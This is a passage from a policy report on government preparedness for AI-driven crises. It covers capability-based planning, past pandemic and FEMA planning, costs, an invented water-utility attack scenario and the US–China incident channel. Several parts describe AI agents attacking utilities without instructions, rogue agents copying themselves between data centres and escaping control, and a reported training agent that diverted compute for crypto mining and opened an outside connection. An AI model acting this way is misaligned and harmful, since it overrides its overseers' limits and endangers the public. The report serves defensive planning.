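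Egan and colleagues suggest that the White House science office and the federal testing centre write a plan now for mandatory testing and information-sharing, in case the voluntary system fails. The plan should state what would count as failure. The system could be judged to have failed if any company that signed the Accord has not named an outside auditor and disclosed what the audit covered by the time the Force reports. It could also be judged to have failed if victims keep discovering break-ins before the developers do.

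Companies could agree in advance on what would make them pause, which work would stop and who would check the fixes. Limits on release make the most sense for an open-weight model that proves dangerous when tested with its safeguards removed. The government would need the legal power to impose such a limit before the model is released, because a developer can publish the files in an afternoon.

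## Deciding which preparations to pay for

Even good rules for AI developers will leave some danger, so governments also have to pay for preparations, such as spare vaccine factories and crews who can run a water plant by hand. Governments can't afford every preparation. One way to choose is to rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top. The other is to fund the response capabilities (things a government must be able to do in a crisis) that would help in many different futures.

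Ranking works well for floods and house fires, which have long records, but badly under deep uncertainty, when experts disagree even about how to estimate the probabilities. In those cases, planners can choose preparations that do acceptably well in most futures and revise them when agreed warning signs appear. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Dutch flood planners and the US military already work roughly this way, and argues that governments have yet to apply the approach seriously to AI.

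### Britain's influenza plan

From 2005 until just before COVID-19, British risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza first among civil emergencies. A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put its likelihood at 3% a year, because the 20th century had three influenza pandemics, and estimated that a "reasonable worst case" would kill 750,000 people. Multiplying the two figures gives 22,500 expected deaths a year.

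The assessments had only one other scenario for a human infectious disease, an outbreak like SARS in 2002–03, with about 200 deaths expected in the 2014 and 2019 versions. Officials therefore had scenarios for a huge influenza pandemic and a small outbreak of another disease, but nothing in between. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

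The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains how this affected the preparations. Officials expected basic contact tracing to stop a small outbreak, and an influenza pandemic to make half the population ill whatever they did. Nobody considered a new disease that would need contact tracing on a pandemic scale, so nobody worked out what testing, tracing and isolation would require. The assessments also repeatedly mentioned a national SARS plan. The Inquiry asked for it, never received it, and isn't satisfied that it existed.

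The Inquiry accepts that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk and still is. The mistake was to assume that preparing for an influenza pandemic would also cover all the other scenarios. The Inquiry calls for planning around several scenarios for each risk and giving less weight to likelihood.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that the office didn't have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. This is a fair objection, but even one more scenario, with a disease that spread differently, might have revealed the lack of mass testing.

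AI fits even less well into the British system. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the national assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. The public register treats AI as a chronic pressure rather than a possible cause of a sudden crisis.

### FEMA's fifteen scenarios

The United States tried planning by capabilities after the attacks of September 2001. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, and the Department of Homeland Security worked out what responders would have to do in each. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) describes how officials narrowed more than 1,600 tasks to about 300 critical ones, then used those to develop a Target Capabilities List with 36 entries.

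Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out floods, the country's most common natural disaster, because it thought responders already had well-tested capabilities for handling them. Officials deliberately didn't rank the scenarios by risk, so they avoided the British mistake. But choosing which scenarios to include had some of the same effect as ranking them.

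Mengesha and colleagues write that the emphasis on terrorism skewed the capability list at the expense of other threats, but GAO's figures suggest a narrower skew. Of the 36 capabilities, 30 were useful for every kind of hazard. Search and rescue, for example, is much the same after a bombing as after an earthquake. The skew was mostly in the prevention capabilities, all of which were about terrorism, and in the funding. The department had awarded $11.3 billion in four years, primarily to address terrorism, and local responders complained that they wanted equipment they could also use in more common emergencies.

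A biased set of scenarios can therefore still produce a fairly general list of capabilities when different crises need the same response. AI crises may overlap less in the responses they need. Search and rescue teams would not help stop a runaway AI agent, and a planner who left that scenario out would probably never list the capabilities needed to stop one.

Putting a scenario on the list doesn't guarantee a good response either. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, and Hurricane Katrina struck less than three weeks after GAO released its findings.

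The list also became dated. By late 2010, FEMA still hadn't decided how to revise it, according to GAO's *Measuring Disaster Preparedness*. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found that federal grants had helped build some capabilities but that gaps remained. According to GAO, FEMA didn't carry out its first national self-assessment of capabilities until 2022.

### Rating capabilities step by step

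Mengesha and colleagues, a small team from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce research programme, published their method in August 2026. It is intended to make the choice of scenarios systematic, so that nobody can fill the list with threats they already favour.

1. Choose the classes of threat. The team used four: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI in biology and AI in cyberattacks.
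2. Describe each class with three yes-or-no dimensions, and write a scenario for every combination. For biology, the dimensions are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether they are authorised to use the AI for that purpose, and whether few or many people have access to it. Three dimensions give 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, scenarios. An accident at an authorised laboratory would be one, and an attack with a widely available model would be another. If several scenarios fit the same combination, the team prefers the more severe.
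3. List the capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. The team listed 65.
4. Screen each capability against each scenario with three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
5. Score the capability from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and from 1 to 3 for side effects.

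The rating ends if the answer to the first screening question is "no", but a "no" to the second means only that the government has to build the capability before the crisis. Raters write down their reasons before giving a score. They also have to judge the capability at a realistic moment, once the need exists and a government acting in good faith would know to act. Otherwise, they might credit a shutdown power with stopping an agent that nobody had noticed yet.

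The government then picks a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability passes it. The main rules are:

- No-regret. The capability is at least partly effective and its side effects aren't severe.
- Decisive-only. It can change the course of the crisis, again without severe side effects.
- Do-no-harm. It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort.
- Load-bearing. It is at least partly effective and has no substitute.
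- Worst-case insurance. It meets the load-bearing test in one of the most severe scenarios, which in the pilot's comparison means the existential ones.

The name "no-regret" overstates how strict the first rule is. A measure can pass it despite significant side effects, and at any price, since the scale ranks financial cost as the mildest kind of side effect.

### The pilot

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Its own members did the rating, and each capability got at most two ratings. They stress that the results are tentative.

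Getting government institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. If a larger study found the same, a government could start building these capabilities before deciding how likely each danger is or how much risk to accept.

The decisive-only rule gave a very different result. Mobilising institutions, which is useful almost everywhere but rarely stops a crisis by itself, passed in just 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%, the highest share.

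All but one of the 13 capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance. Improvising was least feasible for loss of control, where 62% of the ratings that a capability was needed also said a government couldn't improvise it. The figures were 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattack, presumably because health agencies and network defenders already exist. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any. If that is right, a government that pays for half of the capabilities may get much less than half of the benefit.

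Planners have good reasons not to base a budget on this ranking. It is based on only 13 capabilities, so the effect of including the other 52 is unknown. The small team that produced it may also share blind spots. The paper describes four classes of eight scenarios, which should total 32, but it gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. It also has no separate class for military escalation or for accidental failures of infrastructure and markets, and US planners have to cover both.

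Counting every scenario equally is also a judgement. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it gives more weight to the kinds of scenario that are more common in their library, and that adding explicit weights would bring back the forecasts they are trying to avoid. Their method also produces an order of priority but doesn't determine how to divide the money.

### Three capabilities and four scenarios

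A small example with invented ratings shows how much the result depends on the rule. The first number in each cell rates effectiveness and the second rates side effects. "Essential" means the capability has no substitute.

| Scenario and severity | Joint crisis centre | Reserve vaccine production | Power to cut off computing services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus causes a pandemic (global catastrophe) | 2, 1 | 3, 1, essential | Not needed |
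| AI agents attack power and water (national) | 2, 1 | Not needed | 2, 2 |
| A shared AI model fails in hundreds of hospitals (national) | 2, 1 | Not needed | Not needed |
| A runaway agent copies itself between data centres (existential) | 2, 1 | Not needed | 3, 2, essential |

The crisis centre helps in every scenario, but it is never essential because agencies could still coordinate without it, though less well. The cut-off power has significant side effects because ordinary businesses use the same data centres. The next table shows the number of scenarios in which each capability passes each rule.

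| Rule | Joint crisis centre | Reserve vaccine production | Power to cut off computing services |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Decisive-only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do-no-harm | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Load-bearing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case insurance | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The centre ranks clearly first under the no-regret and do-no-harm rules but fails the other three rules completely. The cut-off power ranks last under do-no-harm but is the only option that passes the insurance rule. A planner who only ranked the dangers by likelihood, and put the pandemic first, would have bought the vaccine production first and had nothing for the other three scenarios.

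The choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of rule. If the planner added two more pandemics to the list, vaccine production would pass the no-regret rule in three of six scenarios, while the cut-off power would still pass in two. Vaccine production would then rank higher, even though nothing about the world had changed. FEMA's 12 terrorist attack scenarios have the same problem. Choosing scenarios from a grid of dimensions reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

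Counting the scenarios in which a preparation helps also doesn't account for its price. A centre that helps a little in four scenarios is well worth $20 million a year, but probably not $20 billion.

### What some preparations cost

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines, vaccines and medical supplies, received $980 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. The administration has asked for $938 million for 2027, according to the *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. In ASPR's *PHEMCE Multiyear Budget* (2026), federal health agencies estimate that the stockpile would need about $2.05 billion for 2027, more than twice the request.

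The agencies' estimate for developing and buying new vaccines, drugs and tests is far larger, rising from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. These figures come from the agencies that would spend the money, so Congress has reason to check them. The stockpile's shortfall is easier to believe because up to 13 newly developed products are due to be added to the stockpile by 2029, and they must be bought and then replaced when they expire.

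Pandemic influenza is still the largest investment in any single threat in the same plans (ASPR 2026). This needn't repeat Britain's mistake, because part of the money would improve vaccine manufacturing, which could help against other diseases if the factories can switch products. Planners should find out whether they can before objecting to the focus on influenza.

The European Union pays to keep vaccine production capacity in reserve. In a 2022 call for bids, its health and digital agency, HaDEA (2022), offered €160 million a year to keep factories ready for an emergency. HaDEA (2023) reported that by June 2023 it had contracts with four suppliers to reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year. That is about €0.50 a year for each dose of capacity, excluding the price of the doses themselves.

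Suppose, using invented figures, that a pandemic would cost €1 trillion and that having factories ready would reduce that by 5%, or €50 billion. The reserve would be worth its price if the yearly chance of such a pandemic were above 0.32%. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic alone at 3%. The case for reserve production therefore doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, although a higher risk from AI would strengthen it.

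There seems to be no public cost estimate for a joint crisis centre or a power to cut off computing services. The centre's main expense would be staff. A hypothetical team of 100 people at $250,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or about 2.5% of the stockpile's budget. Unusually, the cut-off power would cost little to maintain but a great deal to use.

### Is civil defence worth it?

Civil defence means preparing ordinary people and local services for a crisis. George Franco, a retired Army Special Forces officer, argues in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI makes civil defence more important. The United States usually copes with a disaster by sending help from unaffected regions, but an AI-enabled cyberattack could hit many regions at once, so each community would have to rely more on itself.

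Franco wants first-aid and rescue training, local stocks of food, water, fuel and medicine, hospitals that can work with damaged computer systems, and incentives for households to buy backup power. He says Sweden and Taiwan have more complete programmes. He doesn't estimate the costs of these measures.

The US has about 130 million households, so small differences in the price of an item become large differences in the total cost of giving one to every household. A booklet that cost $1 to print and mail would cost $130 million in total. A $50 box of food and water would cost $6.5 billion, more than six times the stockpile's yearly budget, and people would have to replace the contents. Home batteries would cost far more, and an incentive to buy them would mostly help people who could afford to pay the rest.

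Hurricanes and winter storms are probably reason enough to pay for the booklet and some training. It seems better to buy the expensive items first for places where many people depend on one supply, such as a hospital or a town's water pumps, than to equip every home.

### Prevention or resilience?

Halving the chance of a crisis saves as many expected lives as halving the deaths it would cause, but the two depend on different people. Preventing a crisis at its source requires a few AI companies to show restraint, or a government that can force them to. Resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, requires action by thousands of hospitals, utilities and local agencies.

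Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model, so a government shouldn't use them to justify restricting people's freedom. They say it should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong.

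They also think that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands will fail, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and training costs keep falling. A country that relies on restricting access has no other defence ready if somebody leaks a model. Restrictions would also leave more products depending on the same few models, which makes it more likely that many products fail at once.

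Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret". Those three include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, and building early warning systems. The fourth group, which includes encouraging open-weight releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue it cautiously and prepare to change course.

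Their claim that whatever protects against existing bioterrorism will also protect against the AI-enabled kind is too strong. Controls on materials and equipment may well protect against both, but DNA screening software missed many proteins that AI had redesigned, until the software's makers patched it. Resilience against AI has to improve as AI does, so it needs funding every year.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* concedes that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but argues that it can gain only a few months before open-weight models catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it needs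 laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is awkward for their case, because a policy that is better in theory may do less good than a cruder one if the government can't carry it out.

The main argument against prioritizing recovery is that some events move faster than any recovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 empty hospital beds for each patient with a new disease. Cases double every 4 days, and the government doubles the number of beds every 30 days. If nobody recovers in the meantime, patients will outnumber beds after about 46 days. Starting with twice as many beds would delay the shortage by less than 5 days, while slowing the disease so that cases double every 8 days would delay it by about 63 days.

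The Inquiry made a similar criticism of British planning, which concentrated on coping with illness and deaths and gave little thought to stopping the spread. But respirators and testing can slow an epidemic without stopping companies from releasing AI models, and Narayanan and Kapoor count defences like these as resilience. The calculation therefore supports spending on early action but doesn't settle whether to restrict AI itself.

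Recovery may be impossible after a few events. Spare hospital beds would do little in a large nuclear war, and nobody could rebuild after an AI system had permanently taken control from humans. The case for prevention is strongest for these events, even though their probabilities are the most disputed.

For most other dangers, planners can do both. A restriction that delays a dangerous open-weight model by six months helps mainly if utilities use the time to patch or disconnect their equipment. A budget that pays officials to negotiate the delay should therefore also pay for that work.

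### Planning for the worst case

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) begins with three events that each upset a recent president's strategy: the attacks of September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they could take. Chorev and Predd think AI could cause an even greater disruption this decade, and that leaders therefore need to be ready to adapt whether or not they expect much from the technology.

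This is a sound argument for thinking about the worst case, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on preparing for it. Planners can always imagine something worse, and a government that paid to prepare for every imaginable disaster would run out of money. Britain's influenza plan also used a "reasonable worst case", with three-quarters of a million deaths, but it still left the country unprepared because it was the worst case for only one disease. Making one scenario more severe doesn't remove the need for several different ones.

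A more moderate approach is to keep a base case and test each policy against more dangerous futures. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman recommend this in a 2026 article, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP.

Insurance against the very worst AI scenarios may also involve fewer measures than it seems. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios all came from one family, the ability to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. The pilot rated few capabilities, so the full list is probably longer. Still, the result suggests that a government could buy some of this insurance by preparing legal powers and practising with the companies that run data centres, without building anything on the scale of a national stockpile.

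Such powers would need limits, because an official could use them against the wrong target or for political reasons. Congress could require two senior officials to approve a cut-off, make it expire within days unless a court extends it, and exempt services that keep patients alive. It could also require a yearly test on a government-owned system. If the test showed that a cut-off took three days to carry out, the power would do little against an agent that could copy itself in an hour.

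## Planning the response to an AI-driven crisis

Preparations help only if somebody uses them in time, and when AI is involved it may be unclear who should do so. The scenario below is invented but uses real agencies, laws and precedents.

On a cold Tuesday in January, AI agents get into an online service that 90 water utilities in five states use to control pumps and treatment equipment remotely. The utilities supply 2 million people. The agents could be working for a foreign government or a criminal group, or they could be acting outside their instructions.

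### Hour 1: the pumps stop

Utility operators notice first, when pumps switch off and the pressure falls. Most assume a part has failed and call the company that runs the service. That company gets dozens of similar calls, so it is probably the first to suspect an attack. Federal officials may not know about it yet. A 2022 law gives owners of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident, and that duty applies only once CISA's implementing rule takes effect.

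Each utility's manager is in charge at this point, together with local emergency and health officials. They need no special powers to disconnect the service, run the pumps by hand and tell people to boil their water, a normal precaution when pressure drops because dirty water can seep into the pipes. They have to decide whether to disconnect before they know what is wrong. They should disconnect if they have the staff to run the pumps, since they can reconnect later.

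Many water utilities will have no plan for an AI-driven crisis. Federal law requires an emergency response plan only from community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and most systems are smaller than that.

### Hour 12: a fake governor

By evening, CISA has linked the failures to one another. In recordings, a voice that sounds like one state's governor says that the water is poisoned and that boiling it makes it worse. Text messages with a health department's logo send people to hospitals for an antidote that doesn't exist.

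The governors lead in their states, where they can declare emergencies and call up the National Guard. At the federal level, a 2016 presidential directive puts the FBI in charge of the investigation, CISA in charge of helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of intelligence work. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the lead agency for water. Nobody clearly leads the response to the fake messages. In 2025 the administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. Officials can ask a platform to remove a message that impersonates a governor, but they have little power to order its removal.

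The President can declare an emergency under the Stafford Act and send water and generators. He probably can't declare a "major disaster", which brings more aid, because the Act limits that term to natural catastrophes and to fires, floods and explosions. When Michigan's governor asked for a major disaster declaration over the lead in Flint's water in 2016, President Obama declared only an emergency. Federal spending on an emergency stops at $5 million unless the President decides more is needed. If drinking water costs $1 a gallon and each of the 2 million people needs a gallon a day, that money lasts two and a half days.

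A 2021 law also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident", which gives CISA a coordinating role and access to a fund. The law's definition of such an incident doesn't seem to require a human attacker, so a runaway AI agent would probably count. However, Congress authorised only $20 million a year for the fund.

The hardest decision is whether to disconnect utilities that use the same service but still have water. CISA generally can't order them to disconnect. The EPA can issue emergency orders, but only if state and local authorities have failed to act, and only over contamination, a possible terrorist attack or another intentional act. Lawyers could argue for days about whether an action nobody told an AI agent to take counts as intentional. Water has no close equivalent to the Energy Secretary's stronger power over the electrical grid, which allows the Secretary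 to order protective measures once the President declares a grid security emergency.

Investigators also discover that the agents run on a Chinese open-weight model. This is weak evidence about who sent them, but the news leaks and members of Congress call for retaliation.

### Day 3: who did it?

Exhausted crews are now running most of the affected utilities by hand. Some hospitals have stopped dialysis, which needs well over 100 litres of treated water per session. The Secretary of Health and Human Services declares a public health emergency. Together with the President's declaration, this lets the department waive Medicare rules so that hospitals can treat patients in other buildings.

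The Defense Production Act lets federal agencies put orders for pump controllers and treatment chemicals ahead of a supplier's other orders. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so planners need to check that they are in force. One permanent section gives competitors some protection from antitrust suits when they make emergency plans together under government supervision. AI and cloud companies could use it now to plan for a crisis.

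The National Security Council has to advise the President on who is responsible while the evidence still fits all three explanations. The answer affects which powers he has. He can freeze assets under the main economic emergency law only if all or a substantial part of the threat comes from abroad. The FBI, with a warrant, can remotely remove malicious software from victims' computers across the country no matter who is responsible, as it did with hacked Microsoft email servers in 2021.

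Some of the agents are running on rented machines at several cloud companies. The companies can close the accounts under their contracts, and probably would. But if one refused, or if closing the accounts would also cut off hospitals, no law clearly lets an official order the closure. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the President to close facilities for "wire communication" after he proclaims a war or the threat of one, but nobody has tested whether a data centre counts as such a facility.

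### Week 2: is it over?

Nothing new has failed for five days, and nearly everyone has water. State officials can lift the boil-water notices after laboratory tests. Showing that no copies of the agents remain is much harder. The company that runs the service wants to reconnect its customers, and the utilities are so short of staff that many would agree. No agency is responsible for certifying that the service is clean. It would be sensible to reconnect a few utilities, watch them for several days and keep the manual crews on call.

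Investigators now think that a criminal group told the AI agents to extort money from one utility and that the agents attacked the others without instructions. They may have trouble proving it, because utilities can wipe the evidence when they rebuild their computers from backups. A response plan should therefore specify who copies the logs before the rebuilding starts.

The finding also affects who pays for the damage. Under a Stafford Act emergency declaration, federal aid covers immediate protection but generally not the permanent replacement of damaged pumps. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed cyberattacks, so a utility's policy might cover an attack by criminals but not one by a foreign army.

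### How AI can weaken the response

False information was a problem in disasters before AI made it easier to produce. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, people spread false claims that FEMA was seizing land, and the agency paused some door-to-door work in North Carolina after reports of threats. AI lets someone produce hundreds of versions of such a claim, in many languages and in the voice of a local official.

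A slow correction makes a false alarm worse. In January 2018, a Hawaii state employee mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming missile to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system, partly because they had no message ready.

AI callers could also overload the hotlines. Even without them, Houston's emergency line received about 56,000 calls within a day during the flooding from Hurricane Harvey in 2017, compared with about 8,000 normally. Suppose a hotline has 50 operators who each handle 12 calls an hour. Together they can answer 600 calls an hour, which is enough for 400 real callers. If AI voices add 6,000 calls an hour and the operators can't tell them apart, only about 9% of the real callers get through. Hospitals and utilities therefore need a separate line whose number isn't public.

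Persuasive AI might be more dangerous in a conversation than in a broadcast. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, released in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study didn't take place in a disaster, and giving to charity is quite different from ignoring an evacuation order, but the results make it harder to assume that people will dismiss a patient, well-informed voice on the phone that tells them the official advice is wrong. Health departments could use the same ability to answer frightened callers, as long as they can check who is speaking.

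Responders can be fooled too. In 2025, someone used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. In the water scenario, a fake call from the state emergency office could tell a utility to reconnect. Most such attempts would fail if recipients acted on an unusual order only after calling back on a number that was on file before the crisis.

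Finally, responders may depend on the service that has failed. When the Canadian operator Rogers's network went down in July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service, and the company's engineers struggled to reach one another because their phones used the same network. Similarly, an emergency office that relies on a cloud-based AI model to translate warnings or sort calls might lose those tools when officials cut off the data centre where the hostile agents are running.

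### What exercises and studies have found

The closest test of a scenario like this one comes from RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the President's senior security advisers. In the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. After a week of game time, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

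The question of who was responsible dominated the discussions. Some participants suspected China and wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but an effective response to a rogue AI agent would need China's help to lock down networks. Participants thought it would be very difficult to do both, so they looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

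In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but doubted the government could do it and didn't know which systems to choose. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines. One group noticed that its plan relied on phone networks the agents had probably compromised.

The exercises had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. The results show what these informed people felt they lacked, but some of them may not have known about plans the government already has. RAND also chose a scenario in which AI had escaped control, which partly explains why participants wanted ways to counterattack a rogue agent.

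*Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that the Institute for Security and Technology ran in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments. They began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, then received signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and that writing a plan for every threat seemed impossible.

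Huang's remark is too strong about the consequences of the water scenario, most of which are familiar. Agencies know how to deliver water, move patients and rush orders for spare parts. The remark is much more accurate about the cause. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argues that no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and that incident-reporting requirements don't fill the gap. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents helps companies that run agents, but it doesn't assign tasks to government agencies.

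*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into detecting a threat, escalating the warning and responding. Its most useful point is that escalation can fail because a junior official who hears that a model is dangerous may not know whom to tell, or a senior one may not understand why it matters. Its cases are hypothetical, but something similar happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

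One set of proposals includes a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular government interviews with AI developers' employees, drills, and a clear division of work among agencies. If a developer were losing control of a system, the government would halt the system's development, secure the model's files and gather experts within 48 hours. The proposals don't establish which law would allow an official to order the halt.

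There is also no clear threshold at which an AI loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The paper warns that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan can do little in the impossible cases, so the paper calls for governments to invest beforehand in reducing the number of systems that an AI could attack.

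### When the crisis begins abroad

A crisis that starts in another country could reach the United States through travellers, shared software or supply shortages. American officials would probably learn about it later than they would about a domestic one, and they would have no authority over the companies involved. The United States also gave up one source of information when it left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

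Some international arrangements could be adapted without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis coordination to market shocks involving AI, and that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents.

CNAS concluded in a 2024 study that an AI catastrophe is disproportionately likely to originate in China, and called this perhaps the study's most underappreciated finding. It attributed the higher likelihood to the Communist Party's push to speed up AI development, its record of mishandling crises, and its censorship of news about accidents.

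The 2026 incidents fit this claim poorly. The agents that broke into other organisations came from American developers, who were also in a hurry and were often slow to warn the victims. The Chinese government is at least considering the danger. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

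But a count of known incidents is a poor test, because it depends on disclosure. If Chinese laboratories had 30 similar incidents and each had a 5% chance of becoming public, outsiders would expect to hear of only one or two. They have heard of at least one. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an agent in training had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine. Censorship also works less well when victims are abroad and can disclose an attack themselves, as Hugging Face did.

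CNAS's claim is also about catastrophes, and none of the 2026 incidents came close to one. CNAS could still be right about accidents that grow while officials hide them, because concealment matters most in those cases. For accidents with the most capable models, the evidence points at least as much to the United States, which has more of those models. "Origin" is also ambiguous, since a criminal in one country could run a Chinese model on hijacked servers in another.

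Planners don't have to settle where an attack began, because resilience measures such as keeping spare pumps are equally useful in either case. CNAS recommends making the United States more resilient as a way to prepare for AI catastrophes abroad.

### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the first attempt failed at talks in Switzerland in 2024, when the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls. The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

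Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two governments agreed after that month's summit to set up a channel and hold further talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a meeting by November.

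There is no public sign that either government has used the channel, and it may not exist yet. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments scheduled the next talks for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

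They also have to agree on which incidents warrant a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Several of the 2026 incidents would have met Triolo's threshold if the victims had been Chinese, but probably none would have met Chan's.

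Each government also needs something to report, which is a problem for the United States because it has no clear federal reporting duty for companies. China has more power over its companies. But Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that China divides oversight among several agencies, and that many of its best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to models.

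Beijing places the AI dialogue within its trade talks with Washington, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. That gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Even if a crisis line works, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

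The channel would still be worth having on day 3 of the water scenario. A Chinese denial of responsibility would prove little, because a guilty government would deny it too. Asking China to shut down agents on Chinese servers would be more useful, because American officials could see whether the attacks from those servers stopped. Using the channel routinely would help each side believe the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. The two governments could start by exchanging reports of minor incidents, or even just test messages.

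### A checklist for judging a response plan

- Can local staff act in the first hour if Washington knows nothing and the phones are down?
- Does the plan name one person, and a deputy, for each major decision, including who answers fake official messages?
- Does it cite the law behind every order, and would that law still apply if no human intended the attack?
- Which actions go ahead before anyone knows who is responsible?
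- How can the public check that a message is real, and can officials correct a false one within minutes?
- Which of the responders' own tools would fail along with the service under attack, or when somebody shuts down the attacker's computers?
- Who can reach the AI developer, the cloud companies and foreign governments at three in the morning, and what happens if nobody answers?
- Who preserves the evidence, who decides that it is safe to reconnect, and who pays for the repairs?
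- Have the people named in the plan rehearsed it in the past year, with at least one surprise that the plan didn't cover?
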